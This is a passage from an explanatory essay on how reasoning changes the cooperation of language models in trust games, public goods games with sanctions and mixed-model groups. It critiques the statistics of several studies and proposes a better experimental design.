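| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 70 | 63 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 3 | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini, the non-reasoning model, sent about half of its money to receivers that paid it back. OpenAI's two reasoning models sent almost nothing to anyone. This was ideal with the receiver that returned nothing, but it gave up about two thirds of the possible earnings with the most generous one. R1, which also reasons, sent more than GPT-4o-mini.

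Li and colleagues attribute the difference to forward planning. In a trace they quote, o1-mini treated the situation as a "one-shot game" and concluded that the receiver would keep everything. R1 first reached the same conclusion but then considered sending a little in the first rounds to test the receiver. They call o1-mini's approach myopic, and credit DeepSeek's models with planning ahead and some ability to reason about the other player.

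A simple calculation supports the charge of myopia. Sending $1 in the first round costs at most $1. If the receiver returns half, the sender gains 50 cents and can then earn an extra $5 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of $45.50. Sending the $1 is worthwhile if the chance of facing such a receiver is more than about 2%. A sender that sends nothing never learns whether the receiver would return money, so it has no reason to start sending in later rounds.

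But o3-mini adapted when the objective changed. When told to be helpful, it sent about $8 in total to the receiver that returned nothing and about $94 to each of the other two. When told to seek risk, it sent everything to the receiver that returned nothing and finished with $0. Its failure to trust therefore depended on the instruction to maximize profit, and a general inability to learn from earlier rounds doesn't explain it.

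Li and colleagues did not test V3 or the original Llama, so their experiment can't show whether reasoning made DeepSeek's models more or less trusting. Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning models trusted less under the profit objective, consistent with Li and Shirado's results. Asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step made no detectable difference, so the gap may come from how OpenAI trained o1-mini and o3-mini rather than from writing out steps.

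In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games, including a trust game, for up to 500 rounds while reasoning in writing, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of trust-game decisions when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 9.5% when it could see the last 80. Across the study's four games, removing the written reasoning often reduced this decline.

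### Separating generosity from strategy

A model can make a high ultimatum offer to be fair or to avoid rejection. To separate these explanations, a tester can have the same model divide the same sum in a dictator game. The dictator gift estimates unconditional generosity, and the ultimatum offer minus that gift estimates the strategic part.

Li and Shirado's models responded to ultimatum offers but never made them, so the offers in this example are invented. The dictator gifts are DeepSeek's real averages.

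| Model | Ultimatum offer (invented) | Dictator gift (measured) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 28 | 17 |

Reasoning reduces the partner's share by 21 points in the dictator game but by only 5 in the ultimatum game, so the ultimatum offers alone would understate its effect. R1 would offer 17 points more in the ultimatum game only because the partner can refuse, and self-interest is enough to explain the difference. If R1 expected a partner to accept 45 points 95% of the time and 28 points 60% of the time, it would earn an average of 55 × 0.95 = 52 points by offering 45 and 72 × 0.6 = 43 by offering 28.

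V3's difference of 1 doesn't show that it would ignore a threat of rejection, because it already gives half and has no need to raise its offer. The two prompts should also be identical except for the sentence about rejection. With 100 trials per game and a standard deviation of 18 points (o1's in the dictator game), the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a difference of less than 5 could be chance.

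The same idea applies to punishment, where the strategic motive is reputation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) used language models to simulate people and found that the simulated people punished 16 percentage points less often in private than in public.

The control for measuring trust is a version of the game in which the receiver can't return anything. Whatever a model sends in that version is a gift, so only the extra that it sends in the ordinary game can reflect trust. *Social Priors* (2026) includes this control, with the amount still tripled. Li and colleagues did not run it, but their receiver that returns 0% is a partial substitute. o3-mini sent that receiver $8 when told to be helpful and sent $94 to the ones that paid it back, so nearly all of its sending depended on repayment.

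## Measuring cooperation in groups over many rounds

The receivers in the ten-round trust game were programs that returned a fixed share no matter how much the model sent. When every player is a model, each choice also changes what the others see before they choose again. A player can repay generosity, stop contributing when others keep their points, or spend points to punish them. Two groups that start out alike can therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation.

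When groups of people play a public goods game over many rounds, their contributions usually fall. The common explanation, which *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) repeats, is that contributors see free-riders earning more and cut their own contributions. The paper tests language models in this kind of repeated game.

Repetition also changes what counts as one observation. A hundred one-shot trials give a hundred independent choices. When seven agents play together for 15 rounds, they make 105 choices, but later choices depend on earlier ones, so the whole game is closer to a single observation.

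### A game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups. In the sanctioning group, members could reward or punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. The other group did not allow rewards or punishments.

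Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. Every agent also received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the receiver 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the receiver. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend.

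Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group. These are their payoffs for one round before anyone rewards or punishes:

| Situation | Tokens kept | Share of the pot | Sanctioning tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | 0 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Six contribute: the free-rider | 20 | 27.4 | 20 | 67.4 |
| Six contribute: each contributor | 0 | 27.4 | 20 | 47.4 |

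A player who free-rides while the other six contribute ends the round with 67.4 tokens instead of 52, a gain of 15.4. Each punishment token removes three of the free-rider's tokens, so it takes six to make free-riding a loss. If each contributor spends one token on punishment, the free-rider ends the round with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have had by contributing but still more than the 46.4 left to each contributor.

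Spending one token is worthwhile for a contributor if it gets the free-rider to contribute again, because each contributor then earns 4.6 more tokens in every later round. As in any second-order dilemma, each would gain even more if someone else spent the token.

Rewards can also support cooperation, though they take more tokens than punishment. Contributing 20 tokens costs an agent 15.4, so it pays off only if the agent receives at least 16 reward tokens that a free-rider would not get. Six colleagues who each give 3 tokens to every contributor would be enough. A reward token gives the recipient as much as it costs the giver, so rewards leave the group's total unchanged, whereas each punishment token destroys 4 tokens.

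Punishment has a weakness in this design, because a punished free-rider can move to the other group in the next round, where nobody can punish it. If all the free-riders gather there, they earn 40 each, while cooperators in the sanctioning group earn 52. Patient players should notice the difference and return.

The agents saw their own last five rounds and an anonymous record of everyone's actions. The program reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could track a particular cheater and retaliate later. The prompts didn't include a goal, and the agents couldn't talk to each other.

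### How reasoning and non-reasoning models played

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the experiment between January and March 2025 with four non-reasoning models and three reasoning models from OpenAI. They tested o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution ranged from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. The table shows the other six models.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
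|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

All four non-reasoning models contributed more than any reasoning model. In a blog post about *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the researchers write that reasoning models contributed less than half as much on average, but this overstates the gap. Averaging the paper's figures for each model gives 9.5 tokens for the reasoning models and 15.4 for the others, so the reasoning models contributed about 62% as much.

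The researchers sort the models into four patterns according to how contributions changed over the rounds.

- Contributions rose in the groups of non-reasoning models. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth.
- Contributions collapsed towards zero in the o1-mini groups, as agents left the sanctioning group.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed. In one game at medium effort, every agent joined the sanctioning group and gave 10 tokens round after round. With no sanctions, each would have earned 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than with full contributions.
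- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting.

One o1-mini agent's history shows how a collapse can begin. In the first round it joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens, but others punished it and its payoff was about −10.7. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it was still contributing nothing in round 10. The blog post on *Corrupted by Reasoning* generalizes from such cases, describing reasoning models as quick to stop cooperating after punishment. That is plausible for o1-mini, but o3-mini at medium effort did not leave the sanctioning group in any of its runs.

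Leaving did not make o1-mini better off. It averaged 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 its agents would have earned if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Each agent gained by free-riding on the others, but the others were copies of the same model and soon did the same.

Two models with the same average can play very differently. o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort both gave about 9 tokens on average. o1-preview gave 15 or more in 46 of its 105 decisions and 5 or fewer in 54, so it nearly always gave a lot or very little. o3-mini at low effort never gave as much as 15 and seldom gave as little as 5. A tester who looked only at the mean would rate them as equally cooperative, although a partner could rely only on o3-mini.

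Contributions also predict earnings less well than Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest when they describe the non-reasoning models as consistently earning more. GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, earned less than o1-preview, a reasoning model. Because rewards cancel out, an average agent should earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token it contributes, unless somebody punishes. By this formula, GPT-4o should have earned 48.2 tokens, and it earned 48.1. o3-mini at high effort should have earned 47.5 but earned only 37. Punishment is the most likely reason for the 10.5-token gap, which would take about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. If nobody in that group had contributed or punished, each agent would have earned 40 tokens, more than the group's actual average.

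### How far to trust these results

o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played a single game, because of cost. One o1-preview game cost about $55, against 28 cents for Llama. The other models played five. These two models are also the only ones in the unstable pattern. Averaging over five games smooths out swings that happen at different times, so some of that instability may come from having only one game to look at. A second o1-preview game could have settled into steady cooperation or collapsed.

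The researchers also checked whether the gap between Llama and o1-mini depended on the details of the game. They changed the multiplier, the price and strength of punishment, and the endowment, running one game for each change. Llama gave between 86% and 95% of its tokens and o1-mini between 7% and 50%, so the gap persisted, though o1-mini's rate varied widely. o1-mini gave least, 1.4 tokens, when the multiplier rose to 2.5, even though a higher multiplier reduces the net loss from contributing. With one game per condition, that could easily be chance.

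They then rewrote the rules as a story about a community project, in which agents made "investments". The share of o1-mini's contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama's behaviour barely changed. The story version also asked for the decision before the explanation, reversing the original order.

In the main version, every model had to write a justification before stating its contribution, which is a mild form of chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o did this 525 times and never gave 5 tokens or fewer. In Li and Shirado's one-shot game, by contrast, a few written reasoning steps made it keep its points in most trials. The games differ in many ways, including whether players can give part of their endowment, but the comparison suggests writing out reasons does not always make GPT-4o defect.

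One-shot scores are also a poor guide to how DeepSeek-V3 plays in groups over many rounds. It contributed far less often than GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game, but slightly more than GPT-4o in a 15-round game with sanctions.

### Groups of people and groups of models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took their design from a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Many participants first preferred the group without sanctions, then moved to the sanctioning group over time. They contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and 92.9% were in the sanctioning group by the final periods. Llama's groups contributed almost as much, but they started in the sanctioning group and stayed there.

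People also gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88, and GPT-4o's ratio was zero. GPT-4o's groups had little reason to punish because they had hardly any free-riders, so it is unclear whether a group that only rewards could keep cooperating if one member persistently defected.

There is some evidence that punishment doesn't work on models as it does on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* used games in which the same four players stayed together for ten rounds, with or without a punishment stage. Being able to punish raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, but lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whatever the model's size.

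### Mixing GPT-4o and o1

Researchers can't tell whether a model exploits others or follows them by grouping it only with copies of itself. Li and Shirado formed groups of four in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, from all GPT-4o to all o1. They ran each mix 100 times, with ten rounds of their public goods game in each run. After each round, players learned everyone's choices and their own earnings.

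Groups of four GPT-4o players scored about 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players about 740. These figures fit the group's gain above its endowments. They can't be total earnings, since a player who never contributed would have at least 1,000 points from the endowments alone. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group, so four players can add at most 4,000 over ten rounds. GPT-4o groups reached 98% of that maximum and o1 groups 18.5%, which is consistent with o1's cooperation rate of about 20%.

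In mixed groups, the o1 players did better than their GPT-4o partners. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so a player who keeps the endowment always finishes the round 100 points ahead of one who contributes. In the first round, GPT-4o cooperated about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. From those two rates one can work out what each player should expect to earn in that round:

| Group | Each GPT-4o player | Each o1 player |
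|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 |

If four people each send an agent into this game, a person who switches from GPT-4o to o1 gains 37.5 points in the first round, whatever the others send, and each of the other three loses 37.5. If all four switch, each gets 120 points instead of 195. Choosing a model is therefore also a social dilemma, at least for one round.

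Over ten rounds, o1's earnings advantage shrank because GPT-4o cooperated less when it played with o1. GPT-4o's cooperation fell faster in groups with more o1 players. In groups with GPT-4o, o1 came to cooperate somewhat more than it did at the start, so it doesn't defect whatever happens. As the two models' cooperation rates converged, so did their earnings. This is probably why the published paper claims only that o1 tends to earn more "at least in early rounds", while Li and Shirado's preprint made the claim without that limit.

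In an evenly mixed group, o1 lowered GPT-4o's cooperation more than GPT-4o raised o1's. The group's cooperation rate started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. It would have stayed at 57.5% if GPT-4o's rate had fallen as much as o1's rose.

That also limits how much an o1 player can gain. Members of all-GPT-4o groups earned about 198 points a round. To earn as much, an o1 player that always keeps its endowment needs at least two of its three partners to contribute on average. Once GPT-4o's cooperation rate falls well below two thirds, the o1 player earns less per round than members of all-GPT-4o groups did.

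GPT-4o's decline has at least two possible explanations. It may reciprocate, contributing less when others do, or it may learn from the feedback that contributing earns it fewer points. In the first round it had to work out the payoffs itself, but a player who contributed alone then read that it had earned 50 points, half of what it started with. A tester could distinguish these explanations by pairing GPT-4o with programs that contribute a fixed amount, and by showing some players the others' choices and the rest only the points.

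With 100 games per mix, chance is a much smaller worry here than in the sanctioning experiment. The narrower range of models is the bigger worry, since Li and Shirado mixed only one pair, both released by OpenAI in 2024. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, so a mixed group today might have no cooperative model for the reasoning model to exploit.

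### When one defector spoils a group

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) covers more kinds of mixture. Each group combined five of six model families, and the agents saw one another only under anonymous labels. With an elected manager who could enforce contributions, all six possible mixtures reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation changed by only half a percentage point in the mixture that left out Qwen, but fell by 9 to 19.5 points in the five that included it.

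Four Claude agents without a manager kept a single Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation for 20 rounds. The paper concludes that a group of five can restrain one defector but not two. The mixtures don't quite support this. One of the five mixtures that lost ground had Qwen but no Grok, the paper's other defecting family. It lost at least 9 points with only one known defector. How the other four models respond to a defector seems to matter as well as the number of defectors. The mixtures vary the model family, not the amount of reasoning, so they are evidence about how defection spreads and only indirectly about what causes it.

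The point at which cooperation starts to fail is also harder to identify in groups of models than in groups of people. *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among language-model agents, records the average round in which somebody first defects. Defection tends to spread in sequence in human groups, but models sometimes defect at random early on or switch back and forth, so an early first defection doesn't necessarily mean that the group is collapsing. When the researchers framed the game as a long one, the reasoning model cooperated more steadily and first defected later. Reporting the first-round and last-round cooperation rates together with the round of first defection would show more than any one of these measures.

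The amount of history agents can see also matters, as *The Memory Curse* showed with long repeated games. The sanctioning experiment limited that history to five rounds, while Li and Shirado showed agents all ten rounds, and either choice could affect the result.

### What a comparison of two models can prove

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) uses a game in which the group must pay in for some time before the pot returns anything. The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which they describe as strong in reasoning, with Meta's Llama3-8B, which they describe as strong in instruction-following and intuition. Llama's groups reached the profitable stage, but Qwen's drifted into free-riding and never did. The researchers conclude that highly rational agents fail in this kind of dilemma.

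The experiment shows that the two models behave differently in this game, and that a game with delayed returns can reveal a difference, but it can't show that reasoning is the cause. The models come from different companies, which trained them on different data and in different ways, and any of these differences could explain the result as well as reasoning does. Neither model is a reasoning model in the sense that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are.

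In a comparison of only two models, the reasoning model would contribute less about half the time even if reasoning had no effect. Running the same pair a thousand times would confirm that Qwen contributes less than Llama, but it would not show whether reasoning caused the difference.

Model family may also explain some of the differences in cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model in the sanctioning experiment, and Qwen was the family associated with falling cooperation in the mixtures without a manager. Average contributions among the four non-reasoning models in the sanctioning experiment ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, a 5-token range that is slightly larger than the 4.5-token gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

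Qwen's free-riding isn't necessarily greed, either. When a project returns nothing until enough players have contributed, a player who doubts the others has good reason to hold back, much as in a stag hunt. The study's results on communication fit this explanation. Agents cooperated much more when they exchanged specific numerical commitments, which others could check, but only a little more when they exchanged slogans. Groups that mixed different agents were also more likely to get past the unprofitable stage.

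Comparing more models gives stronger evidence. In the sanctioning experiment, all four non-reasoning models contributed more than all three reasoning models. If reasoning made no difference and the seven models were independent, this split would happen by chance about once in 35 times. But the models are not independent, because all three reasoning models come from OpenAI. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the rest of OpenAI's training.

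## Separating the effect of reasoning from other differences

All three reasoning models in the sanctioning experiment came from OpenAI, so their lower contributions could result from features of OpenAI's training other than reasoning. This table lists five designs that hold more factors constant, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
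| Two different models, such as GPT-4o and o1 | The game and the prompt | Training data, later training, release date |
| One model with thinking on or off | Also the model | The model may still reason in its visible answer |
| One model at several effort settings | Also the model | Little, but the lowest setting may already include plenty of reasoning |
| One model that the prompt allows or forbids to reason | Also the model | The wording that asks for reasoning |
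| One model before and after training on a style of reasoning | The game, the prompt and the starting model | The training examples may also teach the choice |

### Two different models

In the public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20 of 100. Li and Shirado compared such counts with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the difference that chance would typically produce. Together the two models contributed in 116 of 200 trials, a rate of 0.58. If both models really had that rate, then

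standard error = √(0.58 × 0.42 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.070

z = (0.96 − 0.20) / 0.070 = 10.9

Researchers usually treat a z above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance, so a z of 10.9 makes it practically certain that the two models behave differently under this prompt. But it doesn't show that reasoning causes the difference. The z would be just as large if o1 contributed less because its training data contained more game theory, or because OpenAI trained it less strongly to be agreeable. Running 1,000 trials per model would raise z to about 34 if the rates stayed the same, but wouldn't help identify the cause.

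To draw conclusions about reasoning in general, a tester has to count pairs of models instead of trials. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning version cooperated less in all four pairs in Li and Shirado's preprint, and in the Qwen pair that the published paper added. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all the pairs going the same way would be 1 in 8 for four pairs and 1 in 16 for five. The result is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a z of 10.9 implies.

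DeepSeek's V3 and R1 add little to this count. V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and R1 in none. A z-test gives a z of about 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.08, while Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.25. Even if reasoning removed all of V3's cooperation, a study would need about 200 trials per model to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

### Thinking on and off

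*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of these measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. Affonso randomized the options' letters and order, which avoids the problem that Li and Shirado had when the cooperative choice was always Option A.

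The study includes three thinking pairs. The rates below are percentages averaged across all ten cooperation games, and the intervals are calculated from the standard deviations and trial counts that Affonso reports.

| Pair | Without thinking | With thinking | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 39.3 | −0.5 (−5.2 to 4.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 26.5 | −2.0 (−5.5 to 1.5) |
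| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0 | 36.6 | +5.6 (1.0 to 10.2) |

The Claude Haiku and Gemini pairs are true comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off, and thinking hardly changed how much they cooperated. Thinking did have an effect in other games. In all three pairs, it raised scores in the games that test strategic depth, such as a guessing game in which the winner comes closest to two thirds of the average guess.

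However, the models with thinking off could still write up to 4,096 tokens before naming a choice, and Affonso collected this visible text as reasoning traces. The comparison is therefore between models that reason in their answers and models that also have a separate thinking stage. If a few sentences of reasoning are enough to change a choice, the comparison would miss that effect, because both versions wrote them.

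Averaging over so many opponents also makes the measure less sensitive. With or without reasoning, any model that reciprocates will soon stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, so part of each score reflects the opponents.

Affonso also breaks down each model's cooperation rate by its opponent's last move, which is more informative than the average. After the opponent defected, Gemini cooperated 11.1% of the time without thinking and 6.6% with it, while Claude Haiku cooperated 5.1% of the time without thinking and 3.7% with it.

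R1, by contrast, cooperated after 22.8% of its opponent's defections, compared with 8.8% for V3. After the opponent had cooperated, R1 cooperated slightly less often than V3 (50.7% compared with 54.8%). R1's higher average cooperation rate therefore comes from cooperating more often after defections. That could be forgiveness, or R1's choices may depend less on what its opponent does.

The DeepSeek result is also the weakest of the three as evidence about reasoning, because V3 and R1 are separate models. They completed 328 and 283 cooperation trials, about half as many as the Gemini pair, so their averages may cover different mixes of games and opponents. Li and Shirado found the opposite in one-shot games, where R1 never cooperated. The two studies don't show whether reasoning makes DeepSeek's models more or less cooperative.

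### Changing reasoning effort

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings in their sanctioning game. Its average contribution rose with effort, the opposite of what we would expect if more reasoning reduced cooperation.

| o3-mini | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Contributions of 15 or more | 0% | 10.7% | 65.7% |
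| Contributions of 5 or fewer | 7.2% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Punishments per reward | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Average payoff per round | 43.7 | 41.5 | 37.0 |

At high effort, agents gave 15 tokens or more in 69 of 105 decisions and 5 or fewer in 31. Both generous contributions and free-riding were more common than at low effort, which the average does not show.

Payoffs fell as contributions rose. Compared with what the groups would have earned without punishment, payoffs were about 2 tokens lower at low reasoning effort, 5 at medium and 10.5 at high, so punishment probably reduced payoffs more as effort rose. Whether higher effort made o3-mini more cooperative therefore depends on whether cooperation is measured by contributions or by group payoffs.

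The high-effort column comes from a single game, so one early punishment could have affected the rest of that game. With only three settings, the average would rise at both steps by chance one time in six even if it had no relation to effort.

An effort setting also cannot turn reasoning off. GPT-4o's cooperation fell mostly within the first few reasoning steps. If o3-mini behaves the same way, most of the drop would already have happened at the low setting, and comparing low with high would miss it. A tester should therefore record how many reasoning tokens the model used at each setting and include a condition with no reasoning.

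### Allowing or forbidding reasoning

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on seven open models, in 500-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, traveler's dilemma, public goods game and trust game. They let players see 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 past rounds, and ran each setting three times. The models reasoned in writing for up to 500 words before choosing in the main condition, and gave only a decision in the comparison condition.

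Longer histories generally reduced cooperation when the models reasoned. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of decisions when it could see two rounds, 36.2% with five and 20.6% with 80. Liu and colleagues count a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and cooperation stayed high in the other ten. The 18 include Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%, so the division between the two groups is rough.

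Prompt length alone doesn't explain the decline in cooperation. The researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, and all five tested models recovered much of their cooperation. The prompt was as long as before, so the models must have been responding to what the history contained.

Testing whether reasoning makes the decline worse requires comparing the same models with and without reasoning. The table gives the average cooperation rate (%) across the seven models, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for each model.

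| Game | No history, decision only | No history, reasoning | 2 rounds, decision only | 2 rounds, reasoning | 80 rounds, decision only | 80 rounds, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97 | 43 | 100 | 98 | 89 | 87 |
| Public goods game | 49 | 14 | 75 | 78 | 56 | 51 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 57 | 31 | 64 | 74 | 57 | 39 |
| Trust game | 3 | 4 | 62 | 58 | 40 | 23 |
| All four | 52 | 23 | 75 | 77 | 60 | 50 |

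The no-history columns are the closest match to one-shot games, because players who see no past rounds can't respond to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning lowered cooperation in all seven models, by an average of 54 percentage points. Cooperation fell from 99.9% to 2.7% in Gemma-3-12B and from 100% to 81.7% in Mistral-7B, which changed least. Each model is compared with itself, whereas GPT-4o and o1 are two different models, so this is the best evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation in a one-shot dilemma.

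With two rounds of history, the difference nearly disappears. As the history grows from 2 to 80 rounds, average cooperation falls by 27 points with reasoning and by 15 without it, so leaving out the reasoning roughly halves the decline.

Liu and colleagues emphasize much larger effects. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the trust game when it gave only a decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned. However, they chose this game because reasoning lowered that model's cooperation most there. Reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations at 80 rounds, made no difference in seven and raised it in four. In one of those four, Gemma never contributed to the public good without reasoning and contributed 53% of the time with it.

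Some of the decision-only averages rest on very few independent outcomes. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 66.6% of decisions in the traveler's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, with a standard deviation of 46.9 over three runs. Two runs must have been almost entirely cooperative and the third almost entirely uncooperative. The 500 rounds in each run add little independent evidence, because the players settle into a pattern and repeat it.

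The decision-only results for three visible rounds also look wrong. Without reasoning, Gemma's contribution rate in the public goods game is 79.2% with three visible rounds and 0% at every other history length. With reasoning, its rate at three rounds is 71.0%. Several other models' decision-only rates also jump to about their reasoning rates at three rounds, so the models may have reasoned in those runs by mistake. The table above omits these results.

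The comparison also does not cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning for every model. OpenAI trained the two GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, and they may still do so when told to give only a decision. The reasoning prompt also asks models to think about the rules, the past rounds and their "long-term objective", so removing it may remove a reminder of the goal along with the reasoning.

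### Training one style of reasoning

Forbidding a model to reason shows whether reasoning affects cooperation, but not which part of the reasoning does. To test one part, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning traces that looked ahead to later rounds, and it then cooperated more. They selected the traces by wording, not by the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate as well as to look ahead. Training on equal numbers of forward-looking traces that end in cooperation and in defection would separate the two effects.

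### The goal in the prompt

Even when a study changes only whether a model reasons, it measures the effect of reasoning towards a particular goal, and that goal differs between studies. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points. Defecting is the correct way to do that in a one-shot dilemma, so a model that defects more when it reasons may only be following the prompt more accurately.

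Liu and colleagues told models to maximize their total payoff "in the long run rather than only the current-round payoff". They also told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and that the other player would see their choices. Cooperation can be the better plan under this goal. In their public goods game, three players each have 1 point and the multiplier is 1.5. The game lasts 100 rounds on average. If the other two players contribute until someone keeps their point, and keep theirs from then on, a player who always contributes can expect 1.5 × 100 = 150 points. A player who keeps from the start can expect 2 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 2 + 99 = 101.

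Reasoning that leads a group into early defection therefore works against the stated goal. But once the others have settled on keeping their points, a player who contributes alone gets 0.5 points instead of 1, so continuing to defect may not be a mistake. The no-history condition is harder to interpret because the prompt still said that the other player would see each choice, although neither player could see any history. A model that noticed this contradiction would have had good reason to defect.

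Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents no goal and no hint of what they ought to do. Li and Shirado's prompt also had no goal, but GPT-4o added one, to "ensure self-interest", in the last of its five steps. Reasoning may lower cooperation in this way, by leading the model to fill in a missing goal as it writes. But the request for steps may have produced the self-interest, since dividing a task into steps may also lead the model to state an objective. Researchers could test this by keeping the same number of steps and replacing the last one with a check of the arithmetic.

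The goal a model is given can also make it cooperate so little, even without reasoning, that reasoning can hardly reduce cooperation further. This may have happened with Gemini 3 Flash in *CoopEval*. Only an experiment that tests each goal under each reasoning condition can show how much the goal matters.

### A test that would identify the effect

A test that avoids these problems would include the following.

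1. Use one model with reasoning on and off, and repeat the test on several models. If only pairs of different models are available, count each pair as one observation.
2. Forbid visible reasoning in the "off" condition. Keep every reply, count the reasoning tokens, and report how often the model reasoned anyway.
3. Add a condition in which the model copies out the rules before it chooses. If cooperation falls there too, writing more text may be enough to cause the fall.
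4. Run both reasoning conditions under at least three goals: none, the model's own points, and its long-run total. The difference between the effects under each goal shows how far the instruction drives the result.
5. Adjust the payoffs in a pilot until the model cooperates between 30% and 70% of the time without reasoning, so that the rate can move in either direction.
6. Randomize option labels and order, and use several wordings of each game. Include a harmony game to catch models that misread the payoffs, and a guessing game to check that the reasoning condition changes something.
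7. In repeated games, use fixed-strategy partners so that both conditions face the same behaviour, and treat each game as one observation. With a standard deviation of 30 points between games, roughly what Affonso found for Gemini 2.5 Flash, detecting a 10-point difference four times out of five takes about 140 games per condition.
8. Decide on the main comparison before running the test, and report it for every model and game, including those where reasoning made no difference.

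## Reading what the reasoning traces say

Reasoning traces may show which part of a model's reasoning changes its choices. Affonso collected 545,691 of them, far too many for people to read, so researchers have language models sort traces and then compare what cooperators and defectors write.

### How researchers label traces

Researchers list possible reasons for cooperating or defecting, then have a language model label each trace with the reasons it contains. They check some of the labels by hand and compare how often each reason appears among cooperators and defectors. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did this for their sanctioning game, using 15 reasons grouped into four families.

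| Family | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Economic reasoning | Payoff maximization, Nash equilibrium, free-riding, satisfaction with the current payoff |
| Social cooperation | Cooperative arguments, social norms, reputation, morality, emotion |
| Risk management | Avoiding risk, avoiding complexity, avoiding punishment |
| Control and strategy | Controlling the game, experimenting, sticking with the current choice |

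GPT-4o read each explanation and could apply one label, several or none.

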